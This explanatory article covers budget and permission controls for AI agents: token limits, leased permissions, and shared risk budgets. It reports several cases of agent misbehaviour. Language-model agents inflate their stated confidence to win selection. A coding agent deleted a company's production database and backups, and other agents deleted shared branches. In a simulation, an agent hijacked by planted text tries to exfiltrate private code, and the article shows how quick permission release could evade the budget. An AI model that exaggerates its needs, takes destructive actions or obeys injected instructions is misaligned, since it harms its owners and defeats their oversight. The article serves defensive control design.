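| Recurring demand raises the default | After ten top-ups in ten jobs, the owner starts every job with 450,000 tokens | The limit rises for all later jobs |
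| An inflated claim wins a larger share | The sub-agent that reads documentation overstates its needs | Other sub-agents get less |
| A faulty request corrupts the record | The parent gives a sub-agent a negative number of tokens | The parent's limit rises without approval |

Asking for more tokens uses more of the budget as the conversation grows. The checkout agent has 78,000 tokens left, and its next call will send 38,000. If it uses that call only to repeat a request for 50,000 tokens, its net gain is only 12,000 even if the owner agrees.

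Some designers use these effects deliberately by making access cost more as an agent requests more of it. Designers first used this approach with people, long before there were AI agents.

### Earlier systems that charged for access

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed charging tokens for access to secret documents. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and employees who ran out would ask a manager for more.

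Cheng and colleagues developed the idea in 2007 by adding a zone between "allow" and "deny", in which employees could spend tokens on access that they would be denied under the ordinary rules. A year later, Molloy and colleagues proposed a market where employees could buy the tokens. In 2010, Debin Liu and colleagues gave each job a risk budget, rewarding people who finished with some of it left and punishing those who ran out early.

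*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) describes the most complete of these schemes, designed with hospitals in mind. Hospitals let staff override a refusal because a doctor may urgently need a record that no administrator expected them to need. In a study of Norwegian hospitals that Salim and colleagues cite, staff used the override for 17% of all record accesses, far too many for anyone to check.

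One proposed alternative deducts units from a limited budget each time staff access something, and deducts more for anything outside their role. In one example, an intern has 200 units a week, and an operation that normally uses 7 units uses 35 because it belongs to someone else's role. The intern can do it in an emergency, but at most five times a week, whatever the motive. If the hospital's rules forbid one person to hold two particular roles, the charge is infinite.

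People may handle such a budget badly. Salim and colleagues wondered whether staff would avoid access they needed, to save units for something more urgent, or rush to spend unused units before they expired. Parkinson and colleagues think the idea suits software agents better, since an agent can compare prices before every action without tiring. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the runtime has to enforce the budget.

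### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues call their design elastic least privilege. An agent permanently holds a few permissions and rents others when it needs them. The issuer, a trusted program outside the model, decides on each request and supplies the credentials.

Their example is a coding agent whose user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones:

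| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always holds, at no cost | Reading reported issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can hold without a change of policy by the owner | Reading and changing code in all 50 repositories, and proposing changes |
| Ceiling | What it may never do or combine, at any price | Deletion, administration, and the combination described below |
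| Lease | How long it can rent a permission | Up to 60 minutes to read, 20 to write |
| Budget | What it pays with | Up to 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

No agent may combine text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction, collect private code and publish it. The organisation's security staff set the limit, so neither the agent nor the owner who approves its requests can raise it.

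The agent pays for as long as it holds a permission, whether or not it uses it:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one rented permission. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9.

The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to the forbidden combination:

s = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already present)

The value of s is 1 when a session has none of the three parts, 1.5 when it has one, and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. A part stays on the session's record even after the permission ends, because the agent may still have the data in its conversation.

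The multiplier h makes repeated requests more expensive:

h = 1 + 0.25 × (sum of 2^(−age ÷ 30) over all earlier requests)

Age is the number of minutes since an earlier request. Each earlier request adds 0.25 at first and half as much after 30 minutes, so a permission requested immediately after four others carries twice its normal charge. Refused requests count too, so a loop raises the charge even if every attempt fails. An honest agent that retries after a network fault is also charged more, unless the issuer recognises the retries as one request.

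The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the new total cost for ten minutes without a refill. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all rented permissions, leaving only the baseline. Sub-agents share their parent's budget and history, so an agent can't reset either by starting a new sub-agent.

A request that fits the envelope and ceiling but not the budget goes to the owner. If the owner approves it, the issuer adds exactly enough units to cover the lease. For example, a write permission that uses 9 units a minute for 20 minutes comes with a top-up of 180 units. The agent can spend those units only on the approved permission, in the same session and task, and any left over expire when the lease ends. An agent that gets a top-up to repair a test therefore can't save part of it for reading private repositories.

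### How much access a budget can buy

The budget limits how much power an agent can hold and for how long. Let b be the agent's balance at the start of a period, r the refill per minute, t the length of the period in minutes, and D the total top-ups granted during the period.

The agent can't spend more than it had plus what it received, because the balance never falls below zero:

total cost ≤ b + r × t + D

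Both multipliers are at least 1, so a permission always costs at least its power for each minute the agent holds it. The total of power times minutes therefore can't exceed the total cost:

power × minutes held ≤ b + r × t + D

If the example agent starts with a full budget and receives no top-ups, it can spend at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour. It can therefore hold at most 15 read permissions, or five write permissions, for the whole hour.

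The limit over a day is 7,800 units, of which 7,200 come from refills. Lowering the refill rate is therefore the better first step against slow misuse, since lowering the maximum balance mainly limits short bursts.

The bound holds however the model behaves, but only if every route to the repositories goes through the issuer. If a tool server has kept an old access token, the agent can use that server without drawing on its budget. Revoking a credential also takes a moment, and the bound doesn't include access during that delay.

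Parkinson and colleagues credit the bound to Salim's scheme and restate it for permissions held over time. They acknowledge that the multipliers add no guarantee. The multipliers are meant to discourage some requests and make the budget run out sooner during suspicious ones.

### A repair that costs 93 units or 240

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the prices with two short simulations. They chose the settings to make the design's behaviour visible and used no real model, so the results don't show how agents would behave.

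In the first example, the user asks the agent to fix a failed build in the public repository. The agent has already read public issues, which are untrusted text, so s starts at 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access would let the agent change something external, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

The simulated agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, which costs 9 units. It then adds write access, which, together with a small charge for making a second request, brings the rate to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it finishes and gives up both permissions, having spent 93 units in total. If it had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have paid 240.

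Most of the saving comes from giving the permissions up early:

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Request both and keep them for 20 minutes | 12 × 20 = 240 |
| Request both and release them after 12 minutes | 12 × 12 = 144 |
| Read for 6 minutes, add write access for 6, release both | 9 + 84 = 93 |

The budget would not have prevented the plan that used the most units. After refills, the agent would still have had 460 of its 600 units. It would choose the plan that used fewer units only if it considered how many each plan used.

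Whether agents will do so is an open question. In the design, the agent sees what each new permission would cost and what its unused permissions are costing. It might ignore these figures or save units by leaving the job unfinished. Liu and colleagues' search agents spent more when they could see their remaining calls. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that get no price information, a written instruction to use few permissions, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would show how much the enforcement adds.

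### An attack that the budget alone would not have stopped

While summarising public issues in the second simulation, the agent comes across text from an attacker, who wants it to gather private code and make that code public. The agent starts asking for private repositories at minute 92, one every minute, with permission only to read each.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 | The first private repository costs 3.5 units a minute |
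| 96 | The agent asks to open a pull request, which would publish the code, and the issuer refuses |
| 99 | The agent gets its eighth repository, and the total cost reaches 49.3 units a minute |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner |
| 110 | The budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions |
| 125 | The agent tries again to open a pull request, and the issuer refuses |
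| 130 | The request to the owner expires without an answer |

The ceiling prevented publication. At minute 96 the agent still had about 576 units, enough to cover the reserve of about 450 it would have needed if the issuer had simply charged for the pull request with s at 3. The issuer refused because the session already contained untrusted text and private data. It refused again for the same reason, since the agent had lost its access by then but the code could still have been in its conversation.

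The budget limited the agent to holding eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, a total of about 117 repository-minutes. The general bound would have allowed about 690 over the same 18 minutes, and the multipliers account for the difference. The issuer also combined the ninth request and the 21 that followed into one question for the owner, who would have seen an agent asking for 22 private repositories in order to summarise some issues.

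An attacker could read more repositories by giving up access to each one sooner. Copying a repository may take only seconds, and the agent uses budget only while it holds the permission. With the same settings, an agent that released each repository after a minute could read about 40 of the 48 before its budget was too low for the next. It still couldn't publish them through a pull request, but a budget that depends on how long permissions are held is poor protection against quick copying. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the bound limits access, not harm, and recommend that irreversible actions be subject to the ceiling or require approval every time.

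The ceiling works only if someone has labelled each permission correctly. If a private repository lacks the label for sensitive data, the issuer will allow the pull request. The ceiling also blocks legitimate work, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one after reading public issues. That job would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the code before passing it to a separate session.

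### When repeated requests raise the default

If an agent rents the same permission for almost every job, the baseline may be too small. In elastic least privilege, the issuer counts how many recent jobs needed each permission. When the count reaches a set threshold, such as eight of the last ten jobs, the issuer proposes adding the permission to the baseline. It also proposes removing permissions the agent hasn't used for a long time, and the owner decides whether to make either change.

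Parkinson and colleagues require this decision because frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission, not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. Write access for six minutes during a repair gives an attacker much less opportunity than constant write access. The owner also has to consider the whole baseline, because small additions that each look reasonable can together give the agent far too much access.

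Token budgets can grow in the same way. Suppose a runtime sets each job's budget at 10% more than the previous job used. If the agent always uses its full budget, a 400,000-token budget passes a million after ten jobs, although nobody approved a large increase. Agents often leave part of their budget unused, but the rule sets no maximum for those that don't.

Salim and colleagues suggest that administrators adjust budgets by watching how much people spend. This could reward the wasteful spending spree they worry about, since someone who uses up their last units in December would get a larger budget in January. Continuous refills reduce the problem because there is no final day, but they don't remove it, since an agent with a full balance of 600 units loses further refills until it spends some.

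The owner should therefore look at why jobs keep needing top-ups before raising the default.

### When agents overstate what they need

A parent that divides its budget according to its sub-agents' estimates gives them a reason to exaggerate. In the checkout job, the tracer, the test writer and the reader shared 90,000 tokens and needed them in the ratio 3:2:1. If the reader claims 3 instead of 1, its share rises from 15,000 to 33,750. The tracer's share drops from 45,000 to 33,750 and the test writer's from 30,000 to 22,500, although their work hasn't changed.

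People also ask for more permissions than they need. Salim and colleagues note that staff benefit from asking for as much as possible under ordinary access rules, where permissions are free. Their scheme charges users more for an operation when they perform it through a more powerful role, so unnecessary permissions have a cost.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured exaggeration in language models. Six agents each produced a piece of work and stated their confidence, from 0 to 1, that it was relevant. A coordinator then selected the two with the highest confidence. The experiment changed only the stated rewards and kept the work and the evidence the same.

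When the agents benefited from being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. When Zhou and colleagues then added a penalty for inaccurate confidence, the average increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

The penalty failed near the cutoff because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reward for being selected is fixed. An agent gains by exaggerating whenever

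reward > penalty weight × (exaggeration)²

Suppose selection is worth 0.04 points and the penalty weight is 1. An agent that is 0.1 below the cutoff loses 0.01 points for exaggerating and gains 0.04 from being selected. Any agent less than 0.2 below the cutoff gains more than it loses by exaggerating.

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried subtracting the reward for selection from the agent's score, which leaves only the incentive to be accurate. A second version also adds credit for work that proves relevant and subtracts the value lost when selecting the agent displaces another. Both versions require checking a random sample of the work, including work the coordinator didn't select.

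In this test, the agents had a tool that showed the expected score for each confidence level they could report. With only the accuracy penalty, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. The first remedy reduced this to 2.1% and the second to 0.8%. However, the first more often reproduced the selection that honest reports would have given, in 92.5% of cases compared with 85.5% for the second. The first is also simpler, so a designer could reasonably start with it.

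These results may not carry over directly to token budgets. Zhou and colleagues told the agents exactly what they would gain, while a sub-agent that estimates its token needs usually has no stated reward for getting more. When nothing depended on their estimates, the models Lin and colleagues tested tended to underestimate their token use. Claims about token needs are also harder to audit. The runtime can compare a claim with actual use, but an agent that asked for too much can make its claim look accurate by using the excess.

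The parent can avoid much of the problem when it has enough for every sub-agent. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), a study of dividing limited supplies among people who report their own needs, found that people gained little from false reports when supplies were plentiful, because everyone already received their full demand. It also found that designing against false reports was worth more when demand varied less. When tokens are scarce, the parent can start each sub-agent with a small share and add more as the work progresses, so that a sub-agent gains very little by inflating its first estimate.

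### A wallet that refilled itself

A budget can fail even when requests are honest and records are correct, if every request succeeds. One example is the $1,000 weekend that Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, described to Fortune. He paid for his AI agent from a prepaid wallet that automatically charged another $1,000 to a card whenever it was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). Many of Maxio's staff need approval to spend beyond a set limit, but Jenkins had no such limit.

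Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, argues that an automatic refill removes the one signal that would have stopped the agent, an empty wallet. Jenkins noticed the cost on a dashboard while working with the agent from a phone. The danger is greater when an agent runs unattended, like the coding agent in *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's hosted agents, which retries an unreliable test until morning. With Jenkins's wallet, such an agent could keep going until the card was declined.

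Elastic least privilege also refills its budget, but based on elapsed time, so the agent gets at most 7,200 units a day however quickly it spends them. The wallet refilled in response to spending, so an agent that spent ten times as fast received money ten times as fast. In KeyKOS, the program responsible for refilling an empty meter could instead leave it empty.

An owner who wants refills without interruptions can keep the wallet and limit how often it refills. One $100 refill a day, with no carry-over, costs at most $3,100 in a 31-day month, while a $100 refill whenever the wallet is empty has no monthly maximum.

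### A negative allowance

Concordat, the Python library that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget, had a different fault. Sikaroudi reports that version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances. If a parent with 50,000 tokens gave a sub-agent −20,000, the subtraction would be

50,000 − (−20,000) = 70,000

The parent could now use 20,000 tokens that nobody had granted. It could repeat the request and reach 90,000.

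A parent agent can give a sub-agent a negative allowance by mistake, without any attacker involved. For example, it might subtract the 50,000 tokens already used from a planned 30,000 and pass on the result, −20,000, without checking that it is positive.

The conservation rule doesn't catch the error, because the parent's 70,000 and the sub-agent's −20,000 still add up to 50,000. The runtime has to check each amount as well as the total.

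Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. This rules out "not a number", a special value in many programming languages. Any test of whether spending exceeds that value comes out false, so a budget set to it would never run out. The release also fixed a fault that let the programs running Concordat's agents continue after the dollar budget was exhausted.

Requiring approval would have stopped the wallet from refilling, but it might not have helped with Concordat, where the request looked like an ordinary split rather than an increase. Checking amounts would have fixed Concordat but not the wallet, since $1,000 is a valid amount. A limit on total spending, stored where neither could change it, would have capped spending in both cases.

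### Rules for changing a limit

These failures suggest four rules. The first is that an agent may ask for a higher limit but never set it itself. Anthropic's hosted agents normally follow this rule. According to *Session budgets* in the Claude Platform Docs, a session pauses when it reaches its budget, and no message sent to it can resume it. The developer has to change or remove the budget before the session continues.

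That protection depends on where the developer keeps the credential for updating sessions. If the agent can find it in a file, the agent can raise its own budget. The protection also depends on the code that answers requests. GitHub's *Configure a session limit*, a guide to building on its Copilot coding agent, describes a runtime that asks the user for a decision when a session has used its credits. An application that always answered "yes" would also refill the budget whenever it ran out.

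The second rule is to accept only valid amounts and apply each change once. A Claude session budget must be a whole number of US cents greater than zero. Developers write the number as text so that no program rounds it. A new budget must also be higher than what the session has already spent. A runtime that uses reservations should add them to the amount spent, since calls in progress may still need that money.

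Setting a new total is safer than adding to the old one. If a network fault makes the owner's program send the same request twice, "set the limit to $5" still leaves the limit at $5, but "add $5" adds $10 in total. If a runtime adds amounts, each request needs a unique ID so that the runtime can detect repeats.

The third rule is that extra budget should expire. Suppose the checkout agent gets a 50,000-token top-up on each of ten jobs and uses 38,000 each time. If the runtime lets it keep the rest, it accumulates 120,000 tokens that the owner approved for finished jobs. The restricted top-ups in elastic least privilege avoid this because they expire when the lease ends.

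The fourth rule is to keep a hard cap on total spending, outside the system that grants top-ups. On Claude's platform, developers can set a budget for a deployment, which is a saved configuration that starts sessions. But each session gets its own copy of that budget, so it doesn't limit what the sessions spend in total. A monthly cap on the whole account would limit the total, and a calculation error in the runtime couldn't raise it.

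The outer cap should also be harder to change than the budget inside it. An owner who approves a top-up late at night shouldn't be able to remove the cap with the same click. On Claude's platform, a developer who removes a session's budget can't add one to that session again. Someone who only wants to let a job finish should set a higher budget instead.

For the checkout agent, the owner has set a budget of 400,000 tokens, automatic top-ups of up to 50,000 for progress, and a ceiling of 500,000. The agent has used 322,000, with no calls in progress, and the runtime receives these requests in turn:

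| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for 50,000 after another test passes | Grant it until the job ends | It is within the owner's range |
| The same request arrives again with the same number | Add nothing | The runtime has already applied it |
| The agent gives a sub-agent −20,000 | Refuse | An allowance can't be negative |
| The agent tries to set its ceiling to 900,000 | Refuse | Only the owner can change the ceiling |
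| The owner sets the budget to 300,000 | Refuse, and offer to stop the agent | The agent has already used more |
| The agent asks for another 50,000 after more progress | Grant it until the job ends | The total is now exactly 500,000 |
| The agent asks for 50,000 more | Ask the owner | The total would pass the ceiling |

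## Budgeting the risk of irreversible actions

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, along with the backups. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single API call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and caused a 30-hour outage. One call uses almost none of a token budget, while a hundred sub-agents testing repairs in copies of a company's code, with no network access, could use millions of tokens and change nothing outside those copies.

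Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes similar cases. One agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a live database.

A limit on tokens does little to limit harm, and charging agents for holding permissions limits access more than harm. Some researchers propose a separate risk budget, which limits either the total estimated harm from an agent's actions or the probability of harm. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices tool calls with outside consequences rather than tokens. Of two designs from September 2026, Progressive Risk Vesting limits the probability of a disaster, and the Irreversibility Budget limits likely losses, usually in money.

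### Charging for the power to act

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) presents Progressive Risk Vesting, a design for agents whose sub-agents can start more sub-agents. The owner first defines a catastrophe, such as a shop losing its order records, and sets the highest acceptable probability of it happening over the whole job, say 5%.

Every new sub-agent starts in a sandbox, where outside controls make the catastrophe impossible. There it can read files, draft changes, run tests and start more sandboxed agents without using any of the risk budget. These actions do use compute, which needs its own limit.

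A sub-agent has to pay from the risk budget when it wants to do something that could cause the catastrophe. Wang calls this step activation. It works like this:

1. The runtime records which agent is asking and the exact action, so that the agent can't change the request later.
2. Fixed rules reject anything the owner never allows.
3. The runtime works out an upper limit on the probability that this action causes the catastrophe. This is the charge.
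4. If the charge is more than the remaining budget, the runtime refuses or asks for a narrower request.
5. Otherwise it deducts the charge and authorises one execution, in a single indivisible step.

Suppose the charge is 1% for a deployment and 3% for a change to the live order records:

| Step | Charge | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| The job starts | – | 5% |
| Forty sub-agents try out repairs in copies of the code | 0 | 5% |
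| One of them deploys its repair | 1% | 4% |
| The connection drops, so it deploys again | 1% | 3% |
| Another corrects the live order records | 3% | 0% |
| A third asks to deploy | Refused | 0% |

The second attempt uses another 1% because the first may already have reached the shop. A deployment that goes well also uses its full 1%, since the budget counts the risks an agent takes regardless of how they turn out. If the runtime grants a permission for an hour, the amount deducted has to cover everything the agent could do with it in that hour. A request approved by a person still uses the budget, because it goes through the same steps.

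What sandboxed agents may do depends on how the owner defines the catastrophe. If it is only the loss of the order records, the agents may read a copy of them, but if it includes any access to customer data, reading the copy also counts as an activation.

### Why the total stays within the budget

Let Hᵢ be the event that activation i causes the catastrophe, aᵢ its charge and δ the whole budget. The runtime has to meet two conditions:

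P(Hᵢ, given everything known before activation i) ≤ aᵢ

a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ

Wang proves that the probability of any catastrophe is then at most δ:

P(at least one Hᵢ) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ average of (a₁ + a₂ + …) ≤ δ

The first step relies on the chance of at least one of several events never being more than the sum of their chances. If a deployment has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe and a database change has a 3% chance, the chance that either does is at most 4%, and lower if they tend to fail together. The proof therefore doesn't need the sub-agents to fail independently, which is useful because they often run on the same model and share its faults.

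The average appears because later requests depend on earlier events, so the same job could involve different sub-agents and different requests. The charges add up to at most 5% however the job goes, so the average total can't be more than 5%.

A parent can also give part of its risk budget to its sub-agents, under the same conservation rule as for tokens. The proof always takes the charges as given, and Wang doesn't explain how to calculate them. The first condition is also harder to meet than it looks.

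### When a correct average is too low

Suppose 100 sub-agents each have a repair they could deploy. Fifty of the repairs are harmless, and each of the other fifty has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe. A risk monitor that can't tell the two kinds apart scores every repair at 1%, which is correct on average.

The parent doesn't choose at random, though. It may find that the easy repairs can wait, while the difficult ones need testing on the live shop straight away. If the difficult repairs are also the risky ones, every repair it activates has a 2% risk and pays for 1%:

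| | Charge | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| One activation | 1% | 2% |
| Five activations | 5% | Up to 10% |

The monitor is still accurate for the 100 repairs as a group, so checking it against all of them would not reveal the fault. The owner has to check it against the requests that parents send. Wang adds that the same filtering can happen at every level of a tree of agents. Changing the parent's model or instructions may also change which repairs it picks, and then the old measurements no longer apply.

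### Charging at spawning or at action

If the runtime deducts risk when a repair is activated, the parent can compare as many repairs as its compute budget allows and use only 1% of its risk budget on the one it picks. If the runtime instead deducted 1% each time a sub-agent started, a parent with a 5% risk budget could start only five, even if it planned to use just one of their repairs.

Wang proves that charging for sub-agents when they activate, rather than when they start, never leaves the parent with fewer options, provided the charges and other rules stay the same. Only sub-agents that have started can activate, so the total charge for those that activate can't exceed the total for those that started.

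A simulation of 200,000 jobs estimated how much charging at activation, rather than at the start, could help. In each job, the parent saw an imperfect quality score for every candidate and activated the one with the highest score. Each candidate used a little compute. Charging at the start allowed five candidates, while the best number when charging at activation was 14. Average quality, after subtracting the compute, rose from 0.697 to 0.737, about 6%.

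This simulation used random numbers as candidates and no language model. Wang also capped the true risk of the chosen candidate at 1%, however many the parent compared. In practice, a parent with 14 candidates has more chances to pick one that looks good but is riskier than average, a selection problem the simulation leaves out.

### When authority spreads

An authorised agent may start sub-agents that also ask for authority. Wang uses a simple model to show when the number of authorised agents grows out of control. If each authorised agent starts m sub-agents that ask for authority, and each has a probability s of receiving it, an agent has on average m × s authorised children.

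With five candidates and a 10% chance, that is 0.5. The expected number of authorised agents, including the original one, is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

If each candidate has a 30% chance of receiving authority, each agent has 1.5 authorised children on average, and the expected total number of agents, 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + …, grows without limit. The tree can still die out early if none of the first few candidates receives authority. But if every agent produces exactly five candidates, there is a 68% chance that the tree grows for ever unless something else stops it.

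The threshold is one authorised child per agent. To see its effect on safety, let p be the chance that one authorised agent causes a catastrophe and h the chance that its whole tree causes none. For five candidates,

h = (1 − p) × (1 − s + s × h)⁵

The agent itself must do no harm, and each candidate must either receive no authority or start a harmless tree of its own. Solving this for two values of p gives:

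| Chance of receiving authority | Authorised children per agent | Expected total | Chance of catastrophe if p = 0.5% | If p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002% |
| 20% | 1 | Unlimited | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 1.5 | Unlimited | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Making each agent 500 times safer almost removes the risk in the top row but hardly changes it in the bottom row. In a tree that never stops growing, the small risk recurs so many times that the catastrophe eventually happens. The pattern is the same in Wang's own calculations, where the number of candidates varies.

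Real jobs end, and a risk budget would stop the tree anyway. With a 5% budget and 1% charges, the runtime allows five activations however fast the tree grows. The danger is that early branches use up the budget before the useful repair is ready. To keep the expected charges within the budget, Wang's formula requires

m × s ≤ 1 − charge ÷ budget

In this case the limit is 0.8, so with five candidates the parent can give authority to at most 16% of them. This is a planning figure, because a single job can be much larger than average. Wang treats the model as a diagnostic tool, since real sub-agents don't act or fail independently. Wang's two numerical studies are synthetic and don't measure the safety of real agents.

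### One risk budget for a fleet

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) starts with the problem of agents that each stay within their own limits but together take on too much risk. In its example, fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. When a supplier announces a price rise and all fifty buy at the same time, every order passes its own check even though nobody has approved the total.

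The term "irreversibility budget" appeared slightly earlier in *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which applied it to military agents. In that version, each tool call has a score from 0 to 1, and the agent pauses for a person when the scores reach a limit. Mohammadi instead measures actions by their likely losses and lets many agents draw on the same budget.

A trusted registry, not the agent, classifies each action from the tool, the destination address and the request format, and later checks the classification against the receipt. A hijacked agent therefore can't pass off a final payment as a refundable one. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, it uses the largest risk charge set for any type that could match.

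The price is the loss that would remain after the company had tried every available remedy, such as a refund or a cancellation. Nobody knows this loss beforehand, so the runtime charges an amount that the loss should stay below 95% of the time. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the 95th-percentile loss is 52% of the value. A $15,000 order therefore has an average loss of $3,750 but a charge of $7,800, and the $250,000 budget covers 32 such orders.

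Before an order goes out, the runtime reserves the order's charge in the accounts of the agent, its current job and the company at once. It refuses the order if any account has too little left. As with tokens, a completed order turns the reservation into spending and a cancelled one releases it. The budget refills after a set period, such as a day.

As the budget runs low, the runtime can use a stricter confidence level, which makes each action use more of the budget. It can also put less valuable work last, clear old reservations and group requests for approval. Once the budget runs out, further actions need a person's approval. They then draw on a separate allowance and are recorded as exceptions, so the ordinary budget stays the same. In Wang's design, by contrast, an approved action still has to fit within the original limit.

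### What the purchasing simulation found

Mohammadi ran each version of the purchasing example 300 times. The results below compare the actual losses with the $250,000 that the company could tolerate:

| Control | Agents | Average loss, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | 50 | 2.4 |
| Limits on each agent only | 1,000 | 48 |
| Stop all agents once losses reach the limit | 50 | 1.03, or 2.2 if the losses take time to appear |
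| Shared risk budget | 10 to 1,000 | About 0.48 |

Individual limits were enough for ten agents, but fifty agents exceeded the company's limit in every run without any agent breaking a rule. The shared budget kept losses within the company's limit in every run, but left about half the tolerated loss unused because the charges are about twice the average loss ($7,800 against $3,750).

When hijacked agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through only $459,000. Under the shared budget, each piece carried its share of the transfer's charge, so the number of pieces didn't affect how much got through.

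The budget also blocked legitimate work. It admitted only 14% of the orders that followed the price announcement, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait for the budget to refill. Allowing a person to approve up to 50 further actions raised the share of later work that went ahead to 93%, but added $75,000 in approved risk. When one job went wrong and used up the shared budget, the other jobs completed 48% of their work, compared with 89% when each job had its own limit.

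All of this assumes correct prices. Mohammadi tested three ways for them to be wrong:

| Fault | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
| Hijacked agents get final payments classed as refundable | 77% |
| The event that sets off the orders also cuts recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |

The last fault is the hardest to prevent. If 32 orders of $15,000 go out and the company recovers only a quarter of their value, it loses $360,000, while the runtime's records show $249,600 and no sign of a problem. The runtime could raise its prices when it detects many agents placing the same order, but it has to detect this almost immediately. In a rush lasting 50 time steps, a five-step delay still left 39% of runs over the limit, and a ten-step delay was no better than no detection at all.

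Agents tend to act together. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, when agents with different jobs read the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them then took the same outside action.

Charging the 95% figure can also miss rare disasters. If an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, its 95% figure is zero, so its charge is zero. An agent could take 20 such actions without using any of its budget, yet the chance of at least one disaster would be 56% if they fail independently. Mohammadi mentions another measure, expected shortfall, which averages the worst outcomes. If it were applied to the worst 5%, the charge for this action would be $800,000. Either expected shortfall or Wang's limit on probability suits actions like deleting a database better than the 95% figure does.

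The simulation tested the accounting, not a working product. It left out refunds, and Mohammadi chose the prices instead of learning them from real losses.

### Where the risk numbers come from

Both designs guarantee only that they correctly add up the risk assigned to each action. Someone still has to assign that risk, and no current method is reliable enough for the total to mean much.

The simplest way to set risk weights is to have people assign them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a tool that only reads internal data a weight of 0.5 and a tool that makes irreversible changes a weight of 5. Simply adding these weights would give an agent with eleven harmless reading tools a higher score than one that can make wire transfers, so *Recursive Governance* caps how much the number of tools can add to the score.

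In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an expert lists which actions can undo which others, and how completely. A program then blocks any action that can't be undone well enough. The lists are easy to inspect, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee they are correct. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer-service work, the blocking improved the task score in 8 of 18 combinations. The score measures finished tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the program prevented.

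A model can also learn to score risk from examples. *NEXUS* (2026) trains one on features of an agent's plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. Adjusting the model's scores to match how often plans were unsafe cut the average error to less than a sixth of its previous level. However, the 428 plans were synthetic, so the scores may not match the risks in a real company.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance and charges each action against a risk budget according to how much more loss it could cause than a safe substitute. If the charge for deleting a table exceeds the agent's budget, the runtime records the proposal instead. Chen tested this on a real database with three models, whose task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. The charge for deleting it was about 6,359 units. With a budget of 500, no model could delete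 the table. With 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted it in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Because a large enough risk budget permits even a disastrous action, the owner still needs a separate rule against actions that are never acceptable.

Chen also found ways an agent could be charged too few units for an action. A $500 refund used 675 units of the risk budget, but ten $50 coupons for the same customer used none, because each was small enough to be exempt. Chen fixed this by adding up everything the customer would receive and charging the budget for the whole set before issuing any of it. In another test, an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The runtime treated it as an ordinary outside request and charged 230 units instead of 1,000, until Chen made the runtime inspect the command.

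Even a careful risk estimate can go out of date when an outside service changes. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained that customers could recover storage for 48 hours after deleting it through the website, but not after a program deleted it through the API, which made the API deletion much riskier. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later restored the PocketOS data. Railway staff then told sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that API deletions now also have a two-day grace period. A runtime still using a correct estimate from early April would have overstated the risk of the API call by the summer.

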